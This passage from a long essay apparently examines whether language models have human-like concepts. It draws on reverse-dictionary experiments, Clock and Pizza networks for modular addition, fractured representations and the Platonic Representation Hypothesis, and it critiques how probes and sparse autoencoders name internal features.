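Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) got much more favourable results when they tested whether language models could infer a concept in a reverse dictionary task, where the model is given a description and has to produce the word. Their paper, *Human-like conceptual representations emerge from language prediction*, is an earlier version of the study, mentioned above, that compared models' representations with brain activity. They showed Llama 3 70B some descriptions paired with the right words, then a new description such as "Earth's natural satellite", and checked whether it continued with "moon".

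The concepts came from THINGS, the collection of everyday objects. The model gave the exact word expected 79.5 per cent of the time with one example pair and 89.5 per cent of the time with 24. Exact matching is strict, because "couch" would count as wrong if the expected word was "sofa". The findings were similar for 66 other models, though larger ones generally did better.

Xu and colleagues tested whether the model was merely looking words up. They gave it a misleading example that paired the description it would have to complete with an arbitrary symbol. When this was the only example, the model copied the symbol. As they added correct pairs for other concepts, it increasingly ignored the symbol and gave the right word.

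This rules out simple copying, but not recall. The additional pairs may only have indicated that the model should answer with ordinary words, and it could then have recalled a definition from its training text. Two further results count against recall as the whole explanation. The model did well with different descriptions of the same concept, and it did worse when the words of a description were in the wrong order, so it was using the structure of the sentence.

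The reverse dictionary tests one type of inference, from a description to the word for it. The potemkin benchmark mostly tests what a model does once it has the word and its definition. A model could easily succeed at the first and struggle with the second, especially if the first uses everyday concepts such as sweaters and the second uses technical ones such as Pareto optimality. Even a perfect score on the reverse dictionary would not show what a model infers, or rules out, when told that something is the moon.

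### How models organise categories

Xu and colleagues also looked at how the model arranged its concepts. They averaged its activations for the members of each category, such as animals or food, and assigned each object to the category with the closest average. These assignments matched human categories 92.3 per cent of the time, compared with 77.9 per cent for an older method based on which words occur together. The activations also predicted people's odd-one-out choices 63.2 per cent of the time, close to the maximum of 67.7 per cent set by inconsistency in those choices.

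Models match people less closely when they have to say what things are like. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compares the properties that 21 models list for words with those that people list, after sorting the properties into types. On one set of words, the models' correlations with people ranged from 0.29 to 0.53 for concrete concepts and were much lower for abstract ones. Larger models did not consistently narrow the gap. The models also resembled each other much more than they resembled people, as Geirhos and colleagues found with image classifiers.

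Organising categories as people do should also affect what a model infers. Someone who accepts that all mammals breathe air and that dogs are mammals should accept that dogs breathe air. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026), a thesis, reports that language models' judgements were markedly inconsistent when the models moved up or down a hierarchy of concepts. A procedure that forced the judgements to respect the hierarchy made them more consistent and brought them closer to people's. So a model can represent "dog" close to other animals in its activations and still not reliably apply to dogs what it accepts about animals.

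### Standards from research on infants and animals

Psychologists cannot ask infants for definitions, so they use other measures, such as how long an infant looks at a surprising event. An infant would fail the first step of the potemkin benchmark, which asks for a definition. Defining a concept is an especially easy test for language models, because definitions are common in the text they learn from.

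Research on animals offers two further standards. The first is to exclude simpler explanations of success. Around 1900, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof, until an investigator showed that he was responding to unintended movements by people who knew the answer. The second is to test whether an ability extends to new cases. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two systems that predict how far an object will fall. One looks up past measurements in a table, and the other calculates ½*gt*², where *g* is about 9.8 and *t* is the time in seconds. For times already measured, the table may be more accurate, because real measurements include air resistance. But if the table lists only whole seconds, it has no entry for 2.5 seconds, while the formula gives about 31 metres.

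Chen and colleagues also discuss the philosopher Cameron Buckner's complaint that researchers often compare AI systems with an idealised human. Buckner recommends tests that are fair to different species, as in comparative psychology. A fair version of the potemkin study would first check that people could define each of the 32 concepts, then give them the same tasks.

*How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* recommends such tests for AI too, and suggests that models' unusual failures may reveal an essential part of what we mean by "concept" that earlier research mostly overlooked. Keystones are a possible example. If people who can define a word can usually use it too, nobody has much reason to ask which ability matters until a system has only one of them.

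### A test battery for "borrow"

The following battery is illustrative, and nobody has validated it. It tests the concept of borrowing, which a model can use without visual input. Each row pairs a good inference with a similar bad one.

| What it samples | Good inference | Bad inference |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | Ben let Ann take his bicycle until Friday, so she borrowed it. | Ben sold Ann his bicycle, so she borrowed it. |
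| Consequences | Ann borrowed Ben's bicycle, so she ought to return it. | Ann borrowed Ben's bicycle, so she may sell it. |
| Incompatibilities | Ann borrowed the bicycle from Ben, so he hadn't given it to her to keep. | Ann borrowed the bicycle from Ben, so she can't have ridden it. |
| Odd conditions | Ann borrowed an egg and baked it in a cake, so she owes Ben an egg. | Ann borrowed an egg and baked it in a cake, so she owes Ben that same egg. |

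A responder passes a row only by accepting the good inference and rejecting the bad one, so always saying yes or always saying no scores zero, and guessing at random passes a quarter of the time. Researchers would write many new stories for each row, with different people and objects, to make memorised answers less useful. They would also give the stories to people and record how often people agreed with one another.

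Two additions would test whether the answers are connected. The first is to tell the model, halfway through a story, that the bicycle was a birthday present. It should then withdraw the conclusion that Ann borrowed it, along with the conclusions that she ought to return it and may not sell it. The second is to have the model act, since Sellars counts moves from language to action as part of a word's role. If Ann asks it to advertise everything she owns, it should leave out a borrowed bicycle without being reminded. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) similarly recommends testing whether a model can integrate its understanding across capacities, ideally with evidence from inside the model as well.

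The results should include how often the model answers every question about a story correctly, as well as its score on each row. Suppose a model passes each row in 90 per cent of stories. If its successes on the four rows are independent, it will pass all four in 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, of stories. If it fails all four rows in the same stories, perhaps because it misread those stories, it will pass all four in 90 per cent. The average is the same in both cases, but in the second the model's answers about borrowing are either all right or all wrong in each story.

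## Networks that give the same answers by different computations

Two models could give the same answers about every story involving borrowing and still compute those answers differently. To study this, researchers train small networks that always give the same answers as each other, then compare their internal computations.

The clearest examples are networks that do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to do this with 59 numbers instead of 12. There are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible sums, so the researchers could check whether two networks agree on every one.

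### Two ways to add on a clock face

The two networks that Zhong and colleagues studied most closely both start by giving each number a position on a circle, like the hours on a clock face. With 12 numbers, 0 is at the top and each step of 1 is a turn of 30°. The cosine of a number's angle is its height above the centre, and the sine is its distance to the right.

One network then uses a procedure called the Clock, which adds the two angles. For 0 + 4, it adds 0° and 120° to get 120°, the position of 4.

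The other network uses a procedure that Zhong and colleagues call the Pizza. It takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle, which usually lies inside the circle. For 0 + 4, the midpoint is at 60°, halfway out from the centre. For 6 + 10, which also makes 4, it is at 240°, on the opposite side. The midpoints of all the sums that make 4 lie on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer from the pair of opposite "pizza slices" that contains the midpoint.

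Both networks give each possible answer *c* a score and output the answer with the highest score. For a single circle on which each step of 1 is a turn of *w*, the scores are:

Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor in the Pizza algorithm is the midpoint's distance from the centre. The table shows four sums that equal 4 on a 12-hour clock and gives each point as (height, distance to the right).

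| Sum | Clock: point after adding angles | Clock: score for 4 | Pizza: midpoint | Pizza: score for 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | 1 | (0.5, 0.87) | 1 |
| 8 + 8 | (−0.5, 0.87) | 1 | (−0.5, −0.87) | 1 |
| 0 + 4 | (−0.5, 0.87) | 1 | (0.25, 0.43) | 0.5 |
| 11 + 5 | (−0.5, 0.87) | 1 | (0, 0) | 0 |

The Clock maps all four sums to the same point, while the Pizza maps 2 + 2 and 8 + 8 to points as far apart as possible. For 0 + 4, the Pizza scores the correct answer, 4, at only 0.5, but this is still the highest score, as 3 and 5 come next at 0.43. The Pizza fails on 11 + 5 because 11 and 5 are opposite each other, so every answer scores 0.

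None of the 59 numbers is exactly opposite another on a circle, but some pairs nearly are. The Pizza network handles these pairs by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle may be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle, the network's accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent. With three circles, the Pizza network got 91.4 per cent of sums right and the Clock network got them all right.

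Two networks can share an internal pattern and use it differently. Earlier researchers had found the Clock in a similar network, and the Pizza network also contains a circle, but concluding from the circle that the Pizza network uses the Clock would repeat Firth's mistake inside the network. To tell the two computations apart, Zhong and colleagues had to look at how the networks used the circle. With one circle left in place, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the Pizza network's scores, compared with about 75 per cent for the Clock formula.

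Which procedure a network learned depended on a small difference in design. Both networks were transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer has a component called attention, which controls how much information the network takes from each part of its input. Attention can also in effect multiply two inputs together, which the Clock requires but the Pizza does not. Networks whose attention was fixed at a constant value learned the Pizza, and those whose attention could vary learned the Clock. Some networks seemed to mix the two. Only about 34 per cent of the one-layer networks used circles, and the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves that Zhong and colleagues did not fully explain.

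The networks behave identically only if we compare their answers and ignore their scores. The Pizza's scores are lower for numbers nearly opposite each other, so an observer who recorded the scores could tell the two networks apart without examining their internal computations.

### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of the same method. They compare it to using the Chinese Remainder Theorem to identify a number from its remainders. Suppose a number between 0 and 90 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Only 10 meets both conditions, because the first limits the number to 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and the second limits it to 10, 23, 36, 49 and so on.

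This works because 91 = 7 × 13, but 59 is prime. McCracken and colleagues think that the networks instead use approximate groups, each made up of numbers that are close together on some circle. For example, suppose the numbers run from 0 to 6 and the answer is 3. On a circle in the usual order, the group around 3 is 2, 3 and 4. On a circle in the order 0, 2, 4, 6, 1, 3, 5, it is 1, 3 and 5. Only 3 is in both groups. In their account, single units in the network respond when the answer falls in such a group, and the scores combine the evidence from several circles. The number of circles needed grows slowly, roughly as the logarithm of the number of possible answers.

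The experiments tested this account on Clock networks, Pizza networks and simpler networks without attention, each with one to four layers. If the account is right, each unit's response should rise and fall in a regular wave as the inputs go round the circle. Replacing units with such waves usually left a network's accuracy unchanged, although the later layers of transformers needed more complicated waves. Most of the support for the account comes from these experiments, because the paper's central theorem holds for any unit that responds in a wave. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) proposes a similar view, in which the different designs break the same geometrical operation into different steps.

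Zhong and colleagues may still have been right to distinguish two procedures. McCracken and colleagues give the example of a standard method for searching a network of connections, which remains the same method when programmers write it with different data structures. Whether we count one algorithm or two depends on how much detail we ignore. If we ignored all of it, any network that added correctly would count as using the same algorithm, and the claim that the networks share one would be empty. McCracken and colleagues keep enough detail to exclude a table of all 3,481 answers, which would have no units that respond in waves.

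Their evidence comes almost entirely from modular addition. They conjecture that networks that learn related mathematical tasks use the same method.

### The same skull from two networks

The Clock and the Pizza are both tidy, but *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares a tidy network with a messy one that produces virtually the same output. Each network draws a single picture of a skull by taking in the position of each point and returning the colour there. The picture therefore shows the network's response to every input.

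The tidy network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents, and the program randomly changed the networks that generated them to produce the next 15. Nobody had set out to make a skull. The picture's ancestors first became symmetrical, then resembled a face, and only later a skull.

Kumar and colleagues took a network with the same layout but random weights and trained it to copy the skull using gradient descent, the usual training method. Each unit's activations can be displayed as a picture. In the bred network, left and right match from an early layer onwards, and separate units correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, hardly anything is symmetrical until the final output, and most units show irregular patches that don't resemble any part of a skull.

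The researchers then changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the bred network, changing one weight opened and closed the mouth, and changing another made the skull wink. In the trained network, every change they tried distorted the skull without altering any recognisable feature. They chose the published examples to show each network at its best, but they say the examples are typical and have released the full set.

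Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation "fractured" because it handles one regularity, the symmetry, in several unconnected pieces, and "entangled" because parts that should be independent affect each other. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes such cases as representations that are equivalent when we only observe them but differ when we intervene.

The comparison favours the bred network in one respect. Picbreeder made new pictures by randomly changing networks, so a network whose picture was ruined by every small change would have left few attractive descendants. Changing weights therefore tests the bred network on something close to what its ancestors were selected for. The trained network was rewarded only for copying one picture, not for being easy to alter.

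### How far the skull generalises

Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models are fractured too, and give an example from GPT-3. They asked it how many items someone has in total, with three trials of each question. For 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, it correctly answered 9 every time. For 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 every time. They infer that it used different procedures for stationery and for animals. Three trials of two questions are weak evidence, and GPT-4 did not make this mistake. They accept that GPT-4 may have a single procedure for counting, but it could also have several that all work, just as both halves of the trained network's skull look right.

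Stronger evidence comes from a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. The network kept track of the board, but apparently by using many narrow rules about particular squares, whereas a person would apply a few general rules to the whole board.

Other experiments suggest that fracture is not inevitable. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, generated sequences of symbols, each combining the outputs of five hidden processes. Nothing in the data showed that there were five parts. A network could track every combination of the processes' states, which would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, or track each process separately, which would take 5 × 2 = 10. The networks ended up using about 10, although they had room for more. When the processes were not quite independent, the networks still separated them early in training, even though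 this made their predictions worse.

These small transformers learned from artificial data built out of separate parts, so they don't show what happens in a language model. But they are closer to language models than the skull network is, because they learned by predicting the next symbol.

In *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the skull paper, got tidier internal patterns from gradient descent. They trained a second network to compress the first network's activations, and penalised the first network when its activations were hard to compress. Regular patterns compress well, so the penalty encourages them. A network trained with the penalty to draw a butterfly produced nearly the same picture as one trained without it, but its internal patterns followed the butterfly's structure much better. The messy skull may therefore reflect how Kumar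 and colleagues trained their network rather than a limit of gradient descent.

### Do capable networks end up alike?

If most one-layer networks that add correctly don't use circles, then the fact that a network adds correctly gives us little reason to think it uses them. Similar behaviour would be better evidence of similar internal workings if networks that perform well usually organised information in the same way.

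In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models' representations become more alike as the models become more capable, even when one model learns from pictures and another from text. They argued that this happens because all the models are approaching the same statistical description of the world. They tested the hypothesis by checking whether different models place the same items close together (*Brain-Language Model Alignment*, 2025). *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but adds that researchers have not agreed on what the models are converging to.

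In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue that much of the apparent convergence between networks comes from how researchers measure it. Many measures give unrelated networks a similarity score above zero, and the score grows with the number of units per layer. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks give 144 comparisons and two 48-layer networks give 2,304, so deeper networks have more chances of a high score by luck.

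To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues randomly shuffled how items in one network were paired with items in the other. Shuffling destroys any real correspondence, so repeating it many times shows what scores chance alone can produce. After the correction, the trend towards convergence largely disappeared from measures that compare the overall arrangement of items. Items still had the same nearest neighbours across networks, but the distances to those neighbours did not match. For example, two networks might both place "dog" nearest to "wolf" and "fox", but only one might place it much closer to "wolf" than to "fox".

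Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction could have removed the trend because of how it treats the best match over many layers. They conclude that whether the overall arrangement converges remains open. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the two kinds of measure also compare different things, which makes the contrast between their results harder to interpret.

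The best-supported claim is that capable models increasingly agree about which inputs are similar. This makes it somewhat more likely that two capable models with matching answers are also alike internally, but it is weaker evidence that a model and a person with matching answers are. Models might converge on an organisation that people don't share. The image classifiers that Geirhos and colleagues tested, for example, made mistakes much more like one another's than like people's.

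Two networks can represent the same items as neighbours and still use those representations differently. The Clock and Pizza networks, for example, place the numbers on similar circles but compute with them in different ways. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that convergence between networks does not settle what their representations are about, and connects this to the disjunction problem. It recommends studying what a representation does in the whole system.

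### Which internal differences matter to a concept

Philosophers call it *multiple realisation* when different mechanisms can fill the same role. Sellars relied on something like this when he said that two pieces made of different materials could both be chess queens. On his account, an internal difference between two networks is a difference in concept only if it affects what they would infer, how they would respond to things or what they would do.

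By this standard, the difference between the Clock and the Pizza doesn't matter. One child may work out 8 + 7 by counting up from 8, and another by making 10 and adding 5, but we wouldn't say they have different concepts of addition. Fodor could agree, because he thought that how a link works doesn't affect which concept it gives someone. But it doesn't follow that either network has our concept of addition, because the role addition has in both networks is much smaller than the role it has for us. Neither network can do anything except add, so neither can take 10 + 3 = 1 as a reason to accept 1 − 3 = 10.

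Fracture is more likely to matter. The Babylonian astronomers had two concepts of Venus, so they did not automatically apply what they learned about the morning star to the evening star. A model with separate procedures for counting pens and counting geese might be in a similar position, even if it always counted both correctly. Suppose engineers train it further to use "dek" as a new word for ten, using only examples about pens. A person who learned the word this way would immediately understand "dek geese", but the model might need separate lessons. If so, it would fail to draw an inference that people draw, and Sellars would have a reason to say that it lacked our concept of ten.

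Tests of the model before this training would not reveal the problem. But we could also explain "dek" in a conversation, without changing any weights, and then ask about geese. A test of broad matching can include that question, just as it can include a late announcement that Ann's bicycle was a birthday present. Behavioural tests therefore miss fracture only if its effects appear solely when the weights change.

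Some changes to a network's weights reveal more about its concepts than others. Altering one weight in the skull network is more like a brain injury than a lesson. An injury might leave one person unable to recognise faces and another unable to name them, but this would not show that their concepts of a face had differed beforehand. Further training is more like teaching, and how someone would extend a new lesson to other cases is some evidence of the concepts she already has.

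The results with single weights are therefore relevant only if they predict how a network will learn. Kumar and colleagues expect them to, but the skull experiment does not test this. Sheppard and colleagues offer some indirect support. They trained transformers on division modulo 97. In one run without their penalty, the network learned its training problems in under 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to get 99 per cent of the remaining problems right. With the most effective version of the penalty, networks typically needed about a twelfth as many steps. Tidier activations seem to have helped the networks generalise to new problems, though the penalty might also have sped up learning in some other way.

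## Naming internal features by the inputs that activate them

Zhong and colleagues could work out how their networks added because the networks were small and did only one thing. This is much harder with a large language model, so researchers usually begin by looking for features in its activations and giving them names such as "coffee" or "dog". They mostly choose a name by checking which inputs activate the feature.

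### Training a probe

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a human label from a network's activations. Suppose we want to know whether one layer of an image network distinguishes dogs from other things. We would take four steps:

1. Collect pictures and have people mark each one "dog" or "not dog".
2. Run the pictures through the network, leaving its weights alone, and record the layer's activations *h* for each picture.
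3. Train the probe on most of the pictures to predict the label from *h*.
4. Count how often it is right about the pictures we held back.

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

P(dog) = 1/(1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*)),

where *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts both. The weights define a direction in the activations, which researchers may then call the "dog direction". If a picture measures 2.6 along it, as in the earlier two-unit example, and *b* is −2, the total is 0.6 and the probability is about 65 per cent.

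Suppose the probe is right about 95 per cent of the held-back pictures, half of which show dogs. The layer then carries information from which a simple formula can usually recover people's labels. (The share of dogs matters. If only 1 per cent of the pictures showed dogs, a probe that always answered "not dog" would be right 99 per cent of the time.)

A probe can recover a label from a network's activations even if the network doesn't use that information. A good enough classifier can recover the label from the pixels too. Researchers keep probes simple so that the probe doesn't compute something the network hasn't, but even a simple probe may find information that doesn't affect the network's answers.

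Freiesleben also describes testing with concept activation vectors. Researchers train a linear probe on pictures with and without some concept, then check whether moving a picture's activations along the probe's direction changes the network's answer. The method's developers found that one classifier relied on red to recognise fire engines, and that another associated aprons with women. This is evidence that the network uses whatever the direction picks out. The direction's name still comes from the example pictures, so the method doesn't solve the problem of the orange basketballs.

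### Finding features without labels

A probe can find only what researchers look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, because it learns its own large dictionary of directions and rewrites each pattern of activations as a sum of a few of them. It has two parts:

- The encoder turns the activations *h* into a list of feature activations, *z* = σ(*W*ᵢₙ*h* + *b*ᵢₙ). Here *W*ᵢₙ is a table of weights, *b*ᵢₙ is a list of constants, and σ turns low values into zero.
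- The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its activation and adds up the results, giving the reconstruction *ĥ* = *W*ₒᵤₜ*z* + *b*ₒᵤₜ.

Training adjusts the weights to make the following sum as small as possible, on average:

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + *z*₃ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity term, which penalises the autoencoder for using many features or large activations, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

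A layer with two units might have a dictionary of three directions, each of length 1: "red" (1, 0), "round" (0, 1) and "tomato" (0.6, 0.8). If a picture of a tomato produces the activations (3, 4), the autoencoder can reconstruct them perfectly as 3 of "red" plus 4 of "round", or as 5 of "tomato". With λ at 0.1, the loss is 0.7 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so training favours "tomato" alone.

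The feature names do not come from the autoencoder, which produces only numbers. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) therefore treats a sparse autoencoder as a set of linear probes whose labels nobody knows yet.

### Labelling features automatically

An autoencoder may have millions of features, too many for people to label by hand, so researchers use a language model. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, quote the standard procedure, which in outline is:

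1. Run a large body of text through the network and collect passages that make the feature active, typically those that activate it most.
2. Show them to a language model and ask it to describe what the feature responds to.
3. Give a language model the description and some new passages, and ask it to predict how active the feature will be on each.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, which is the description's score.

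Suppose a feature responds to the letters "coff", and the labelling model describes it as "references to coffee". On four new passages, about coffee, a coffee shop, tea and rain, the feature's activations are 8, 8, 0 and 0, and the model predicts 10, 10, 0 and 0, so the correlation is 1. If we add a passage about a coffin, the feature's activation is 8 and the model predicts 0, so the correlation falls to 0.67. But people write about coffee more often than coffins, so a random sample of text might not mention coffins, and the correlation would stay at 1.

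### Firth's step inside the network

Put in general terms, researchers often reason as follows:

1. This feature is active when people would say "red".
2. So it represents red.

Researchers infer what concept a feature stands for from when it is active, just as Firth inferred what concept a child expresses by "red" from when she says it. The same objection applies, because step 1 leaves open what the network infers from the feature's activity and what it treats as ruling out that activity. Automated labelling complicates this by replacing the people in step 1 with a language model. A high score shows that two networks agree on when to apply a description, which is a form of narrow matching.

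The parallel is imperfect because a feature is not a speaker. When the child says "red" of a white cup, an adult can ask what she means or tell her she is wrong. A feature's activation is a number rather than a claim, so a high activation for a green apple is an error only if the rest of the network uses it as a sign of red. Researchers may also mean less by "represents red" than Firth meant by a concept. A researcher who means only that the feature carries information about red has good grounds for saying so, but she repeats Firth's step if she goes on to say that the network has our concept of red.

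Unlike in Firth's example, researchers can also change a feature's activation and see what happens to the output, because later layers receive that activation. This could reveal part of the feature's role that a list of inputs leaves out. But as Ronge and colleagues point out, automated descriptions are based only on when features are active, not on how they affect what the model does.

### A feature that fires on 95 per cent of dogs

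Suppose a feature is active on 95 per cent of pictures of dogs and on 5 per cent of other pictures. "Dog" seems a good name for it. Now suppose that 1 per cent of the pictures the network receives show dogs. Out of 10,000 pictures, we would expect:

| | Feature active | Feature inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Everything else | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

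Only 95 of the 590 pictures that activate the feature, or about 16 per cent, show dogs. In a test with equal numbers of pictures of dogs and of other things, 95 per cent of the pictures that activate the same feature would show dogs.

Looking at the strongest activations could hide the problem. If the dogs activate the feature more strongly than anything else, the top 20 pictures will all be dogs, and a person or language model that sees only those will call it the dog feature.

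The network could still use the feature to recognise dogs. The feature is 19 times as likely to be active for a dog as for something else, so its activity raises the odds of a dog from 1:99 to 19:99. Later layers could combine this with other evidence, such as fur or a lead. But the disjunction problem arises again, because the percentages don't determine whether the feature means *dog* and is wrong 495 times, or means something broader and is never wrong.

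### Names that fail

Misleading names are an old problem in this research. Jørgensen and Hansen cite Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues, who in 2021 described an "interpretability illusion" in which the apparent meaning of a neuron varied with the dataset used to identify it. For example, the sentences that most activate a neuron might all be about football in a collection of news reports but about weddings in a collection of novels. A researcher who had only the news reports would choose a convincing name that didn't fit the novels.

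Ronge and colleagues looked for similar failures in the features of sparse autoencoders. They used Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion weights, and ready-made autoencoders with about 32,000 features for each of its 32 layers. They first reproduced the kind of success that the AI company Anthropic had reported for one of its own models. A feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on passages about coffee in English, German and Japanese. They then tried steering, which means raising or lowering a feature's activation while the model writes. When they raised the coffee feature's activation, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with "coffee" instead of "a margarita".

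Other features did not fit their names:

- One labelled "references to coffee" was active on "coffin" as well as "coffee", and seemed to respond to the letters "coff".
- One labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was not active on the word "coffee" alone, but was active after "cup of" and "drank", even when the next word was "poison".
- One labelled as being about climate change was active on over 96 per cent of tokens, the words and parts of words into which a language model divides text.

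We learn almost nothing about a token's topic from knowing that the last feature is active. Even if the feature were active on every token about climate change, learning that it was active would raise the odds that a token was about climate change by only about 3 per cent. The strength of its activation might be more informative, but we can't tell from the name whether it is.

Names also failed to distinguish features from one another. Ronge and colleagues found five coffee features in a single layer and listed ten words or phrases to fit each feature's description. For example, they listed "WiFi" for the feature described as "references to cafés and coffee culture". If the descriptions were accurate, each list should have activated its own feature more than the other four. After rescaling to make the features comparable, only two of the five lists did. Random matching would give one on average.

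Steering also had unexpected effects. When Ronge and colleagues slightly increased the activation of a tennis feature, the model's stated favourite sport changed from baseball to soccer. It changed to tennis only when they increased the activation further.

Ronge and colleagues chose these examples from about a million features, so the examples do not show how common such failures are. They argue that even a few easily found failures should worry anyone who wants to use features to keep AI systems safe. That is reasonable for safety, but to decide whether a network shares a concept, we also need to know whether the problem is in the name or in the feature. "The letters 'coff'" may accurately describe the coffin feature, in which case only the name was wrong. There may be no short description that fits the feature that is active on almost everything.

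### Features that depend on the dictionary

Some problems remain even if the labelling model describes every feature as well as possible. In the tomato example, training favoured "tomato" over "red" plus "round", so the "red" feature would be inactive on a red tomato. Researchers call this feature absorption, because the specific feature has absorbed part of the general one. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words that start with "s", which may fail to respond to "short" because another feature responds specifically to that word. Someone who used the general feature to find words starting with "s" would then miss "short". Researchers can detect absorption by training a probe for the same concept and looking for inputs where the probe responds and the feature does not.

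The dictionary also depends on chance. Barez and colleagues report that autoencoders of the same kind, trained on the same data from different random starting points, often share fewer than half of their features. Common features with clear meanings tend to reappear, while rare ones vary much more.

Two dictionaries can divide the same activations into different features and both be accurate, as two maps can divide the same country into different regions. So if one dictionary has a feature for sarcasm and another reconstructs the activations equally well without one, we can't conclude from the first dictionary alone that the model itself uses sarcasm as a unit. Barez and colleagues recommend describing features as one valid approximate decomposition of the activations, not as the true features.

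### Better labels and better dictionaries

Defenders of sparse autoencoders have replied most directly to criticism about steering. *AxBench* (2025) tested ways of making a language model write about a given topic and found that simple methods worked better than autoencoder features. Asking for the topic in the prompt worked best. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that the test used poorly chosen labels and the same steering strength for every feature.

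They labelled features again, using posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". For each feature and tag, they counted how many posts with the tag the feature picked out, and how many without it. They kept the 50 best pairs that passed their other checks, and chose a steering strength for each feature. With these changes, steering came close to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights, but prompting was still better. They add that prompting has an unfair advantage, because the model's developers trained it to follow instructions.

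Their score is stricter than a check of the strongest activations. It starts from the F1 score, which combines the share of a feature's activations that are correct with the share of the target that it finds:

F1 = 2 × correct activations / (2 × correct activations + false activations + misses).

For the dog feature, this score is 190/(190 + 495 + 5), or about 0.28. Jørgensen and Hansen adjust the number of false activations as if every tag applied to one in a thousand posts. The dog feature would then score about 0.04, so a feature can score highly only if it is hardly ever active on posts without its tag.

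This is good evidence that some features are named accurately, and that the results in *AxBench* were partly due to bad labelling. But the procedure keeps only the best features, so it isn't evidence about the typical one. Autoencoders were also appealing partly because nobody had to say in advance what to look for, whereas the new labels can only be topics that Stack Exchange users had already tagged.

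Other researchers have improved the autoencoders. The usual sparsity term makes activations too small even when a feature is clearly present. Some newer designs avoid this by keeping only a fixed number of the largest activations. Barez and colleagues warn that better reconstruction does not reliably make the features more useful. They also describe recent work that retrains the language model along with its autoencoder and keeps the features' directions at right angles to each other, so that each pattern of activations has only one description in terms of features. This makes the description less arbitrary, but it changes the model that researchers wanted to understand.

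A newer alternative to labelling is to train a second language model, often a copy of the one being studied, to describe the studied model's activations in ordinary sentences. Barez and colleagues report a 2026 finding that a system can pass standard tests of such descriptions without access to the activations. A description can therefore be fluent and correct about the text without containing any information about how the model represents it.

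### What Freiesleben and Räz conclude

Philosophers had raised similar doubts about image networks. Freiesleben applies his two conditions, activity for a concept's instances and a role in predictions, to network dissection. This method compares the area of a picture that activates a unit with the area that people have marked as, say, an airplane. The score is the area where the two overlap divided by the area they cover together.

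Freiesleben finds the results unimpressive. The method counts a unit as detecting a concept if the score is above 0.04. If the unit responds to 100 small squares of a picture and people mark 100, an overlap of only 8 squares passes, because the two sets cover 192 squares in total and 8/192 is about 0.042. The best examples the developers showed scored no more than 0.3. In one network, 37 units counted as airplane detectors. When the developers removed units in later work, performance on the relevant class fell by only about 8 per cent on average, though by 50 per cent in one case. He concludes that networks probably do not store human concepts in single units.

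His criticism is strongest against single units. Sparse autoencoders are partly a response to it, because their features are directions across many units. But his two conditions also apply to directions, and the usual labelling procedure tests only the first.

Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, is more optimistic about what networks learn. Network dissection revealed a unit for airplanes in a network trained only to classify scenes, such as airfields and hangars. Räz takes such cases as evidence, of the sort Sellars would want, that networks learn inferential relations between concepts, for instance that an airplane is a sign of a hangar. On this view, networks therefore learn something about meaning as well as extension.

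Räz acknowledges that we identify the concepts from sets of examples, which leave their meaning open. Where we see a plane, the network may detect a shiny tube with horizontal bars. If so, it has learned a relation between shiny tubes and hangars. We need to name the unit correctly before we can say which inference the network has learned, so we can't use that inference as evidence for the name.

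Räz also points out that network dissection can choose only from a fixed list of concepts. The best match may be wrong because the right concept may not be on the list, a difficulty philosophers of science call the problem of the bad lot. Jørgensen and Hansen's Stack Exchange tags have the same limitation.

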